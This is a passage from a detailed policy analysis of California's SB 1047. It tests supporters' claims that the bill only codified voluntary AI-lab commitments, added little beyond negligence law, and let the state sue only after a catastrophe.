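Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by then, as the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the published policies that month. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later edition of that comparison, says that every policy METR studied set capability thresholds, such as for help with biological weapons or for automated AI research. Each company also committed to evaluating whether its models were approaching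 those thresholds and, if they were, to tightening security and strengthening safeguards. The core of SB 1047's safety protocol would have been familiar to these developers.

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI did not publish comparable frameworks until around the time of the French summit in February 2025, and xAI's was only a draft. All four could plausibly have been regulated under the bill, but whether it would cover any company was still a forecast. According to the committee staff, the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill.

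xAI is the weakest case for Wiener's sentence. It was never among the White House signatories, so its relevant promises rested on the three-month-old Seoul text, and it had yet to write the plan that the text called for. SB 1047 would also have applied to developers that had promised nothing at all. Wiener himself stressed in his July letter that the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters, as long as it trained a large enough model. For a foreign lab that had signed neither document there was nothing to codify.

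None of this contradicts the press release's wording, which claimed only that the largest companies had made these commitments, not that they had kept them or that every company had made them. But someone who heard that the companies had "already" made these commitments might well have assumed that they were honouring them.

### How far the companies kept their promises

The best evidence on this comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using wording from the White House text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. The indicators included whether a company had red-teamed its models internally and whether it had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point for each indicator the researchers could confirm from its own documents,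 available by the end of 2024.

OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 54%. (Earlier versions of the paper gave the average as 52% and 53%.) Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them, including Meta, scored zero.

The scores measure public evidence, so a company that kept every promise but published nothing about it would have scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the companies had promised public disclosure only in the commitment on reporting, and that a company may have good security reasons for not describing its defences. The 17% therefore probably understates how well companies protected their weights. It is still a poor result for a promise made to the public, who had no way to check it.

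The average also includes companies that SB 1047 would probably not have regulated, such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all likely candidates for regulation under the bill, and each scored at least 60%. Also, 13 of the 30 indicators come from the four commitments that the bill hardly touched. A study designed around SB 1047 would have left out those indicators and might have produced quite different numbers.

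Even so, the results make it harder to argue that the bill added little because the labs had already promised to do what it required. Writing a promise into law adds only the threat of enforcement for a company that has kept it, but a company that has not kept it must also do new work.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. In his July letter Wiener warned that voluntary commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy, which had been among the most detailed, with a new version. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Wiener had warned about.

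SB 1047 would have let developers change their protocols, so it would not have fixed Anthropic's policy in place. It also did not require any company to pause training. But it would have banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and no company could have removed that ban by changing its own policy.

### Little new, yet necessary

Supporters' two arguments were thus somewhat at odds. They said that the bill added little because the labs had already agreed to do what it required, but also that the public needed it because nobody could hold the labs to those commitments.

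Both arguments appear in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which Wiener sent on 11 August to Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman who opposed the bill. He described the duties to test models and reduce risks as reasonable because they "comport with commitments" made at the White House and in Seoul. He also wrote that the public "should not have to rely on voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments". After the veto he put the second argument more strongly. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* he called the labs' commitments admirable but said that such promises "rarely work out well for the public".

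Yoshua Bengio combined the arguments in the same way. Andrews reports in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that Bengio compared the bill's safety requirements to the White House commitments and regarded basic testing as a minimum that many of the companies should be able to meet. In the same opinion article, Bengio wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework".

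The two arguments are consistent if the first concerns what companies had to do and the second concerns what happened if they did not. A person who promises to repay a friend and then signs a contract to do so owes the same money, but the friend can now go to court. Codifying a promise normally means making it enforceable, and few listeners would think a law without enforcement was much of a law. Some people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* saw the commitments similarly, as a quick and flexible first step that let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action.

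This reply works for the five duties that fully matched a commitment. A lab that had promised to assess its models before release had little reason to object to a law requiring it to do so. The reply is weaker for the partial matches, because there the bill changed what the labs had promised as well as making it binding. Labs had promised to "work toward" sharing information, and the bill required a report within 72 hours. It also replaced thresholds chosen by the companies with a standard that a court would apply.

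Supporters could argue that the duties with no match in the voluntary commitments (the audit, the signed statement and the whistleblower rules) were a way to enforce those commitments. A state cannot enforce a rule if it cannot tell whether companies are following it, and these duties would have let it find out. On this view, they added no new safety obligations and only made the existing ones enforceable.

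I find that a good argument for including these duties in the bill, though it does not rescue the press release.

Many laws are enforced through complaints and investigations, without a yearly outside audit or an annual declaration from a senior executive. The legislature chose a more demanding system that included both, and the companies had not volunteered for it. Wiener's sentence left out these requirements, which were the most clearly new part of the bill. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill's main addition to existing law would be transparency. He did not compare the bill with the companies' promises, but that comparison leads to much the same conclusion.

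The sentence is literally true, since the bill did codify commitments that the largest companies had made. But it is incomplete, because a listener would take it as a description of the whole bill and would not expect the bill to require an auditor or a signed statement to the Attorney General. The July letter, which added "and other important safety requirements", was accurate, as were the narrower statements by Gandhi and the committee staff.

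### The auditor in the 2026 accord

A later promise helps check whether outside audits were already an industry commitment in 2024. On 29 September 2026, two years to the day after Newsom's veto, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

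The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole arrangement.

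The third layer is much closer to SB 1047's audit than anything in the White House or Seoul texts, because the outsider examines the company's controls as well as its model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, welcomed the commitment to several layers of audits and reviews as a significant step, which suggests but does not prove that the signatories saw it as new. Companies often promise the same thing twice, and the accord's first layer, which addresses cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, repeats much of what they had agreed to in 2023. The wording of the earlier texts is better evidence that the commitment was new.

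Even the 2026 promise commits the companies to less than the bill required two years earlier. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers involves publishing them or reporting to any state official. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also doesn't set a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards among themselves.

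The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". A legislator who now required those six companies to hire an outside auditor could fairly claim to be codifying their commitments, but in August 2024 the companies had made no such joint commitment for Wiener to codify.

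## The claim that the bill asked no more than negligence law

Supporters also argued that the bill added little because the courts already required AI companies to be careful. Under tort law, people can sue whoever wrongfully harms them. Under negligence, the most general kind of tort, a company that carelessly injures someone must compensate them, whether its product is a ladder or an AI model. Supporters reasoned that if SB 1047 only required developers to take reasonable care, it imposed no new duty.

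People who made this argument claimed quite different things. The most defensible version came from a law professor and the boldest from Wiener.

### From a professor's remark to a senator's letter

Shortly after the August amendments, Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, discussed the bill by phone with Gary Marcus, a writer on AI who supported it. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus paraphrases Ramakrishnan as saying that on liability the bill "mostly clarifies" what was probably already true but not yet widely known. Marcus quotes him directly as saying that the duty of reasonable care and tort liability "apply to AI developers, just like everyone else", but that they cannot deter people who are unaware of them. Ramakrishnan was talking about liability, which is only part of the bill, and even there he allowed for exceptions.

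The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* ends similarly, noting that developers could already be liable for carelessness and that the bill "provides more clarity than existing tort law". This comes just after a list of the audits, statements and incident reports that the bill would require.

A Brookings commentary made the broader claim that, because reasonable care already applied to AI developers, the bill "largely clarifies what reasonable care means for frontier development" rather than "creating new, potentially burdensome compliance standards". The next sentence of the commentary says developers must "also" undergo yearly audits, publish their safety protocols and build in a kill switch.

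Wiener had gone further in his July letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. He pointed out that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, whatever the company's size or the model's cost. He wrote that the liability in his bill was "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law", because only the Attorney General could sue under it, and could sue only developers of the most expensive models. He was answering the charge that startups faced new liability, so he compared who could sue whom, not what developers had to do from day to day.

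### What a negligence claim requires

California's general negligence rule is in section 1714 of its Civil Code, which dates from the nineteenth century. It makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause to others through "want of ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the victims brought the injury on themselves. A claim under this rule has four elements, and the person suing has to prove all of them.

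Suppose a builder digs a trench across a pavement and leaves it uncovered overnight, and a passer-by falls in and breaks a leg. The builder owed passers-by a *duty* of care, and committed a *breach* of it because a careful builder would have put up a barrier. There is *causation* if a barrier would have prevented the fall and the fall was the kind of accident that made the open trench dangerous. The broken leg and the medical bills are the *damage*. If everyone had walked round the trench, nobody would have a negligence claim, even though the builder was just as careless.

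Negligence requires fault, but some torts do not. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* illustrates the difference with a neighbour's dog that slips through a fence and damages a car. Under strict liability, the neighbour pays no matter how well built the fence was. SB 1047's supporters were right to stress that the bill did not impose strict liability for catastrophes.

They were also right that negligence law covers AI companies in principle. In *AB 316 (Krell)*, a 2025 analysis of a later bill, California Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote that the prospect of paying for negligent design, testing or deployment gives companies a financial reason to invest in safety, and described this as current law. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan calls ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability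 that clearly applies to AI developers. He thinks it can cover careless internal use of a model, poor protection against theft and the open release of a dangerous model. The bill's drafters worried about much the same routes to disaster.

Existing law may be stricter than the bill in places. If courts decide that AI models are products, developers could face product liability, some of which does not depend on fault. But Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

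### Where the law on AI was unsettled

Knowing that a rule applies in principle is not enough for a developer to predict how a case would end. In 2024 each of the four elements of negligence was open to argument, especially in the kind of catastrophe the bill was about.

The first element of negligence is duty, and judges decide as a matter of law whether a defendant owed one. The California Supreme Court has stressed that "Duty is not universal". Judges are more reluctant to find a duty where the immediate cause of the harm is someone else's crime, because people who did nothing to create a danger usually have no obligation to protect strangers from it. If a terrorist used Larkspur's model to make a pathogen, the company would probably argue that it had done nothing to create the danger. The victims would answer that Larkspur helped to create the danger by building the model and releasing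 it without adequate safeguards. The victims' argument seems stronger, but no California court had ruled on anything like it.

Breach is hard to establish because a jury has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, and a new industry has little settled practice to measure a company against. Scholars also disagree about whose standard to use. Ramakrishnan cites Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi, who would hold AI developers to a professional standard like the one for doctors.

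Negligence is also hard to prove, because a victim can see what a model did but the company holds the records of how it trained and tested the model. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, courts should let a jury infer carelessness from the behaviour alone. He presents this as a development of the law, so plaintiffs cannot yet rely on it.

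A criminal's involvement also complicates causation. The victims would have to show that the attack would not have happened without the model, which might depend on what the attacker already knew and could have found elsewhere. They would also have to show that the crime did not break the chain of causation between the company's carelessness and their injuries. Courts usually ask whether the crime was foreseeable, and a company would find it hard to deny that it was if its own tests had shown that the model could help make a pathogen.

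The bill partly answered this question for the state's own lawsuits. It defined critical harm to include harm that a model "materially enabled", so the Attorney General would not have had to show that the model did the damage by itself. Mowshowitz thought that background law would probably have worked this way anyway, and that the wording gave additional assurance. Nobody could know in 2024 whether the definition only clarified the law or extended it to cases where a court would otherwise have let the developer off because a criminal intervened.

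The cases that have reached the courts since then are of a different kind. Ramakrishnan lists a series of lawsuits over chatbots, many brought by families after a suicide. In 2025, a federal court in Florida declined to dismiss one of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and the companies later agreed to settle it along with four others. These cases make it more plausible that negligence claims against AI developers can reach a jury, but they provide less guidance on a developer's responsibility for a stranger's cyberattack.

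The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers that publishes influential statements of the law, is still working on civil liability for AI. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names Ramakrishnan as one of the two scholars leading the drafting. He was accurate when he told Marcus that the bill mostly clarified what was "likely" to be true, because the law was not yet settled. Brookings left out that qualification, although its basic point that reasonable care applies to AI developers was well supported.

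### Losses of money alone

Andreessen Horowitz argued in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), its reply to Wiener of 2 August, that developers' existing liability was smaller than he had claimed. The firm wrote that most people use software under a contract with the developer, and that courts then reject negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning financial harm without injury or property damage. It supported this by quoting the California Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*.

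Kwang Sheen had two further loans secured on his house, of about $168,000 and $82,000. He fell behind on them and asked Wells Fargo in January 2010 to change their terms. According to his complaint, the bank never gave him a decision, and its letters led him to believe that his house was safe. The bank later sold one of the loans, and the new owner foreclosed in 2014. Sheen sued Wells Fargo for handling his applications carelessly.

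In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.*, published by FindLaw, the court held that the bank had no duty in negligence to review Sheen's applications with care. His claim arose from a mortgage contract and his loss was financial. The judges reasoned that contracts would become less reliable if people could sue in negligence whenever a contract disappointed them. They also thought the legislature was better placed to weigh the interests of borrowers in default against those of people looking for affordable loans.

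The economic loss rule applies outside contracts too, because courts worry about unlimited liability to an unlimited number of people. In an earlier case, local businesses sued over the income they lost when a massive gas leak kept customers away. The court said that liability for such losses is "the exception, not the rule".

Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right that existing liability has a large gap. If Larkspur's model gives a retailer bad pricing advice that costs it $2 million, the retailer can usually recover only what its contract with Larkspur allows. Ramakrishnan's article gives the example of a negligently built AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. He argues that the customer currently cannot recover from the developer in negligence, and he wants the courts to change this.

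But the gap matters less for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. Mass casualties are physical injuries, so the economic loss rule does not protect a company that negligently causes them. The families of people killed in a biological attack would also have no contract with the developer.

The rule could have mattered for the bill's other measure, $500 million of damage. If a cyberattack used a model to destroy the transformers supplying a city, the power company would have lost property and could sue in negligence. A thousand shops that closed for a week would mostly have lost sales, and they usually could not sue. SB 1047 let the state seek monetary damages without defining "damage". If a court had counted lost sales, the state could have based a case on losses that the shopkeepers could not have recovered. On that reading, the bill went beyond negligence law in the kind of loss it covered,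 which is a better argument for Andreessen Horowitz than the one about contracts.

The firm did not apply its view of existing law very consistently. Earlier in the same letter, it called the bill unnecessary because federal criminal law already prohibited creating bioweapons and carrying out large cyberattacks. Those laws mainly target the attacker, while the bill concerned whether the developer had been careful.

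### The bill beside negligence law

The table sets the enrolled bill against ordinary negligence law in California.

| Point of comparison | Negligence law | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to take care | Anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of injury | Developers of covered models, with separate duties for operators of large computing clusters |
| Standard | Reasonable care | Reasonable care for safeguards and other measures against risk; fixed requirements elsewhere |
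| Harm at issue | Injury or property damage of any size; purely financial loss only as an exception | Critical harm |
| Who can sue | The injured person | The Attorney General; employees, for court orders against retaliation |
| Before anyone suffers harm | Normally no claim | Duties that a developer can breach even before training starts |
| Outside check | None | Yearly third-party audit |
| Filings with the state | None | Yearly statement of compliance, reports of safety incidents |
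| Publication | None | Safety protocol and audit report, with redactions |
| Contracts that shift liability | Often valid between businesses | Void where the liability arises from a violation of the bill |
| Affiliated companies | Separate, unless a court finds grounds to look behind the corporate structure | Jointly liable if the court makes two findings |

The first half of the table largely supports Wiener. The bill used the familiar standard, applied to far fewer companies than negligence law does, and concerned only the most serious harms. It also created no general right for private parties to sue, though a minor exception let an employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger ask a court for a temporary order.

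However, the "reasonable care" standard applied only to the developer's safeguards, its testing procedure and "other appropriate measures" against risk. The bill also imposed fixed duties, such as having a written protocol and an auditor. A developer that lacked either could not have excused itself by showing that a sensible company would have done without it.

The duty to carry out the safety protocol "as written" went further than negligence law. Suppose Larkspur's protocol requires a particular test, but halfway through the year its engineers find a better one and switch to it without first amending the protocol. In a negligence case, Larkspur could defend the switch as the more careful choice, and its departure from the protocol would only be evidence against it, but under SB 1047 the departure itself would have been a breach.

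Two further provisions would have changed ordinary rules on who ends up paying. The first would have voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation of the bill, or shifted it to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. Larkspur could not have licensed its model to a hospital chain on condition that the hospitals paid whatever Larkspur might owe under the bill. Some contracts that excuse a party from the consequences of breaking the law are already unenforceable in California, so the provision partly restated existing law. But businesses often agree that one of them will cover the other's losses, and the bill would have voided such agreements in these cases.

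The other provision dealt with corporate structure. Companies in a group are normally responsible only for their own debts, and courts disregard that separation only in exceptional cases. SB 1047 would have required a court to disregard it, as far as the law allowed, if the court found that affiliated companies had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, and that this would prevent the state from recovering what it was owed. Each company could then have been liable for the full amount. A developer that put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with no assets would have been an obvious target.

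Andreessen Horowitz treated the audit and the other compliance duties as an expansion of liability. That confuses what a company has to do with what happens when it gets sued, but the firm was correct that the duties went beyond tort law. It added that auditors and companies would struggle because nobody had agreed on standard measures of AI safety. Negligence law has the same difficulty, but companies face it only after an accident, whereas under the bill they would have faced it every year.

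Brookings was wrong to deny that the bill created "new, potentially burdensome compliance standards". A yearly audit is a compliance requirement in the ordinary sense, and no court had imposed one on AI developers through negligence law. The word "largely" could make the denial accurate if the new duties were a small part of the bill. But four of the ten subdivisions of section 22603 deal with the audit, the statement of compliance and the incident reports, not counting the duty to publish the protocol. To its credit, the commentary listed the audit immediately afterwards, so an attentive reader could correct the error.

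### How a court would have judged reasonable care

The better half of Brookings's sentence was that the bill clarified what reasonable care means. Its support is in section 22606, where the California Legislature listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken the care that section 22603 required:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it put the protocol into practice
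- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models
- the quality and rigour with which it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm

All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so the quality of a developer's protocol would not by itself have decided whether the developer won or lost.

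Most of this resembles current practice in negligence cases. Courts hear evidence about a company's internal rules and about what others in the same trade do, but they do not treat common practice as a complete defence, since a whole industry can be careless. The bill's comparison with other developers applied that idea to AI. It would have given a company some reason to keep up with its competitors, but matching them would not have guaranteed that it had done enough.

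Developers would have learned from the list which evidence counted, but not how much they needed. It did not specify which tests to run or how large a risk was unreasonable. A company's lawyers would have known to ask for a rigorous investigation and good records, but they would still have had to guess what a jury might find unreasonable. "More clarity" is a fair description of the list if it isn't taken to mean certainty.

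Marcus wrote that the bill could help to avoid cases like that of the Ford Pinto, in which companies that should have known better fail to act, because it made the quality of a company's internal investigations relevant. But he considered the reasonable care standard "somewhat weak" and feared that companies worth billions would easily defeat it in court, though he noted that he is not a lawyer.

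### A careful company that skips its audit

Suppose Larkspur released its model in September 2026 after thorough testing. In 2027, its executives decide that the previous year's audit taught them nothing, so they do not commission another. They keep up their security and follow their protocol. Nobody steals or misuses the model, and nobody is harmed.

Negligence law provides no remedy here. Larkspur owed a duty of care and probably met it, since all its actual precautions were sound. Even if a jury disagreed, the missing audit caused no injury. A worried member of the public who sued would lose at once.

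SB 1047 would have treated Larkspur's year without an audit as a violation. The state could have asked a court to order the company to hire an auditor, but it could not have fined the company without harm or an imminent risk. The duty to hire an auditor did not come from negligence law, whether or not the audit would have been useful.

Suppose instead that Larkspur meets every requirement of the bill, but carelessly releases an update that makes its model unreliable on medical questions. A nurse relies on the model, and a patient receives ten times the right dose of a drug and dies. The family may have a negligence claim against Larkspur, and perhaps one against the hospital. The Attorney General has no case under SB 1047, because a single death of this kind is far below the level of a critical harm. Wiener had this sort of case in mind when he called the bill's liability narrower than existing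 law, and it gives his claim some support.

The bill and negligence law would have overlapped only when a developer was careless and a catastrophe followed. Mowshowitz wrote that in that situation a negligent company would already face lawsuits under existing law and probably lose heavily, perhaps with punitive damages. After a disaster, he wrote, the bill would mainly add a safety protocol and a risk assessment for the court to consider, and clear authority for the Attorney General to sue. Because he also listed the publication and audit duties that would apply before any disaster, his version of the claim is more accurate than Wiener's or Brookings's.

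### What private plaintiffs could have made of a violation

Section 22608 made the bill's duties "cumulative" with those under other laws and preserved all existing rights and remedies, so a developer could not have answered a private lawsuit by showing that it had complied with SB 1047. Wiener's comparison therefore offered companies limited reassurance, because any liability under the bill, however small, would have been added to their existing liability.

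Clauses like this are common, and the word "cumulative" does not mean that every duty was new. Where the bill required reasonable care, it mostly repeated an obligation developers already had and let a different party enforce it.

It is harder to tell whether victims of a disaster could have used a breach of the bill in their own negligence cases. The bill did not address this. Under the general rule in section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if the defendant broke a law, the breach caused death or injury to a person or property, the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belonged to the group the law was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

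Some breaches of SB 1047 would have fit this rule well. If Larkspur had released a model without the required safeguards and an attacker had used it to kill hundreds of people, the victims' families could have argued that the legislature passed the bill to prevent such deaths. They would still have had to prove that the lack of safeguards helped cause the deaths.

A skipped audit would have helped the families much less, because they would have needed to show that an auditor would have found the weakness, that the company would have fixed it in time, and that the attack would then have failed. A late statement of compliance would hardly ever have caused a death. Larkspur might also have argued that the legislature gave enforcement to the Attorney General to keep private plaintiffs from relying on the bill at all. The clause preserving existing rights and remedies supports the opposite reading,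 but no court had the chance to decide.

The documents might have mattered more to private plaintiffs than the presumption. Under existing law, plaintiffs have to use a developer's internal records to work out what precautions it took. The bill would have made the developer publish its protocol and an auditor's account of whether it had complied, so a plaintiff's lawyer could have started with both. This would have strengthened private claims without creating a new right to sue, and a developer reading Wiener's letter could easily have overlooked that effect.

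*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the lack of openness at many AI labs makes it difficult to verify their safety claims or to establish liability when harm occurs. It proposes documentation duties modelled on those in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. If this is right, requiring companies to keep records is partly a way to make negligence law work, which is a reason to support the requirement but also to doubt that negligence law already includes it.

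The description "mostly clarifies" fits a later California law, AB 316, much better. It stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Judiciary Committee staff who analysed the bill in 2025 knew of no defendant who had won with that argument. They mentioned Air Canada, which told a British Columbia tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and still had to pay a passenger about $812. AB 316 removed a possible defence but left plaintiffs to prove everything else as before, and it did not require anyone to hire an auditor or send anything to the state.

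### When the standard was reasonable assurance

Ramakrishnan, Brookings and the summary described the bill after its standard had changed to reasonable care. Wiener's letter came earlier, when the bill still required "reasonable assurance".

Reasonable care is about a developer's conduct, while assurance is about how confident the developer can be in the result. Suppose Larkspur runs every test a careful lab would run, and it remains unclear whether the model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Under a standard of care, compliance would depend on whether a reasonable company with those results and safeguards would release the model. Under a standard of assurance, Larkspur might be unable to comply however hard it tried, because the available tests could not give it enough confidence.

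This was a realistic problem. Brookings acknowledged that discovering everything a large model can do is difficult, and that the industry's methods for doing so were still developing. The proviso that reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty eased the problem, but it did not specify how much certainty was enough.

Supporters themselves accepted that the August amendment weakened the standard. Brookings judged that the old standard probably required more care and more confidence, and that replacing it traded some rigour about safety for more legal certainty, since courts had been applying reasonable care for hundreds of years. Mowshowitz called the new standard "more relaxed". If they are right, the July bill's central safety duty alone required more of developers than negligence law did, and the bill also required audits and reports.

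Wiener's statement was accurate about which companies the bill affected and who could sue them. It was incomplete because the bill added to existing liability, under a standard that was probably stricter. He also wrote that the state could sue only if a catastrophe followed, which the bill's text at the time did not support. The letter would have given most startup founders a correct idea of their own position, since the bill did not apply to their companies, but a lawyer at a large lab would have needed a fuller account.

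### What negligence law leaves out

Legal scholars have recently debated which kind of tort liability suits AI, and many consider negligence too weak. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online essay, argues that current law is inadequate because it requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. Its author favours strict liability but concedes, in the discussion below the essay, that liability deters large disasters only when they come with smaller, more likely accidents. A company may never have to pay damages for a small failure before a catastrophe, and the catastrophe itself may be too unlikely to affect the company's behaviour.

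Ramakrishnan, by contrast, argues that negligence rather than strict liability is the best foundation for tort law in this field, partly because it can account for the benefits that AI models bring to people other than their developers and customers. He argues that stricter rules might lead companies to withhold useful capabilities.

But he also finds a problem that no liability rule can solve. If a lab looks hard for dangers, a plaintiff can later use its records to show that it knew about them, whereas a lab that does not look can more easily argue that the disaster was unforeseeable. Failing to investigate can itself be negligent, but outsiders may find it hard to prove what a company would have discovered. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society depends on these same companies to find and disclose the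 risks. He wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to have the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are properly investigating and reducing risks.

SB 1047 would have gone some way towards that. It would have required developers to test, keep the results and let an auditor see them, so a developer could not have protected itself by declining to test. This is consistent with what Ramakrishnan told Marcus in 2024, since he was then speaking only about liability. But it gives supporters a better argument than the one Brookings made. If negligence law discourages companies from looking for danger, the bill's duties to test, record and submit to an audit were valuable because they required more than negligence law does.

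## The claim that the state could act only after a catastrophe

Wiener argued that the bill added little liability, partly on the grounds that it limited when the state could sue. In his 1 July letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, he wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" the developer of a covered model failed to evaluate its safety or take steps against catastrophic risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

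It is fair to hold Wiener's sentence to the bill's exact terms. The sentence was more precise than most of the campaign's statements, because "if and only if" rules out any other grounds. Wiener was also writing to correct other people's errors, and he asked that the debate rest on "what the bill actually does".

### The enforcement rules on 1 July

The 20 June version of the bill was in print that day, and the next appeared on 3 July, according to Plural Policy's list of versions. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the June version's enforcement rules when they analysed the amendments that produced it. The Attorney General could ask a court for several remedies if he had reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the bill.

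Most of the remedies were court orders. The court could issue an injunction, which requires someone to do something or stop doing it, and could order the model deleted or shut down. It could also award damages to people harmed by the violation. The staff wrote that a court could grant these remedies only where there was harm, or an imminent risk or threat to the public.

The state could also seek a civil penalty, a fine that a court imposes without a criminal conviction. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. The staff did not say that a penalty required harm.

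Wiener's sentence matches neither half of this scheme. The state could have sought an injunction against an imminent threat before anyone was hurt, and it could have acted on harm that fell short of a catastrophe. A violation alone was enough for a penalty. The staff may have omitted from their summary some limit on penalties that was in the section itself. But they had stated the condition for the other remedies one sentence earlier, and the August amendments would make little sense if that condition already applied to penalties.

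Wiener was wrong about when the Attorney General could "file a suit", because the state could sue for an injunction before any harm occurred. He was writing to reassure startups, whose founders most fear ruinous damages, and those do depend on harm. There would be little to correct if he had written that a developer would pay for a catastrophe only if it had neglected its duties. His office's press release in February had been more accurate, since it mentioned imminent threats as well as severe harm.

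He also knew that the enforcement rules were likely to change. He had promised the privacy committee that he would restructure them with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which approved the bill with amendments on 2 July, the day after his letter. But the letter described the bill in the present tense and did not mention that the rules would change. The sentence would have been wrong about the 3 July text too, since the bill allowed penalties without harm until August. According to the digest on Plural Policy, the 3 July text also let the Labor Commissioner sue, so for some weeks it was no longer true that "only the Attorney General" could. The enrolled bill dropped the Labor Commissioner's power to sue.

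Elsewhere in the same letter, Wiener discussed a form of liability that required no catastrophe. Developers had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and he correctly explained that only someone who knowingly lied would be guilty. An executive who knowingly lied about a harmless model would still have committed perjury. Perjury is prosecuted as a crime rather than pursued in a civil suit, but it was still a form of liability under the bill.

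### What the August amendments changed

The sponsors' own account of the August amendments is hard to reconcile with the July letter. Calvin wrote that developers now risked civil penalties only for violations that "actually cause harm or imminent risk", and that this change answered concerns about "premature enforcement". Those concerns would have had no basis if the bill had already made the state wait for a catastrophe.

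A Brookings commentary called this the most significant amendment and said that the Attorney General had previously been able to sue over "negligent pre-harm safety practices". It also reported that Anthropic had requested the change, whereas Calvin referred only to "stakeholder concerns". If Brookings is right, Anthropic, one of the best-informed AI companies, asked the legislature to remove a power that, on Wiener's account, the state did not have.

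The sentence was therefore wrong when he wrote it, even on a generous reading. It also undersold the bill. The privacy committee's staff had argued for regulation by quoting a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean acting too late.

The amendments did more than narrow enforcement. The table compares the committee staff's summary of the June text with section 22606 of the enrolled bill.

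| Remedy | Text in print on 1 July | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main civil penalty on developers | No condition of harm | Only for specified harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent, then 30 percent, of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour | 10 percent, then 30 percent, of the market cost of the computing power used for training |
| Injunction | Only after harm or at an imminent risk or threat | No condition in the section itself |
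| Damages | For people harmed, on the same condition as injunctions | No condition in the section itself; punitive damages also listed |
| Shutdown or deletion of the model | Named, on the same condition as injunctions | Not named, but the court may grant "any other relief" it considers appropriate |

The condition of harm or imminent risk had in effect moved from injunctions to penalties. After August, companies were better protected against fines, but a company opposing a court order could no longer cite a condition in the bill and had to rely on the general law of injunctions.

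The penalty calculation changed too. Suppose Larkspur spends $200 million on computing and $40 million on data and other costs apart from labour. Its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $24 million under the June rule and $20 million under the enrolled bill. The enrolled bill valued computing power at average market prices at the time of training, so a discount would not have reduced a company's penalty.

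### What section 22606 allowed

The enforcement section of the enrolled bill is identical to the one in the 22 August text. It first lets the Attorney General sue "for a violation of this chapter", meaning a breach of any of the duties, and then lists what a court could award.

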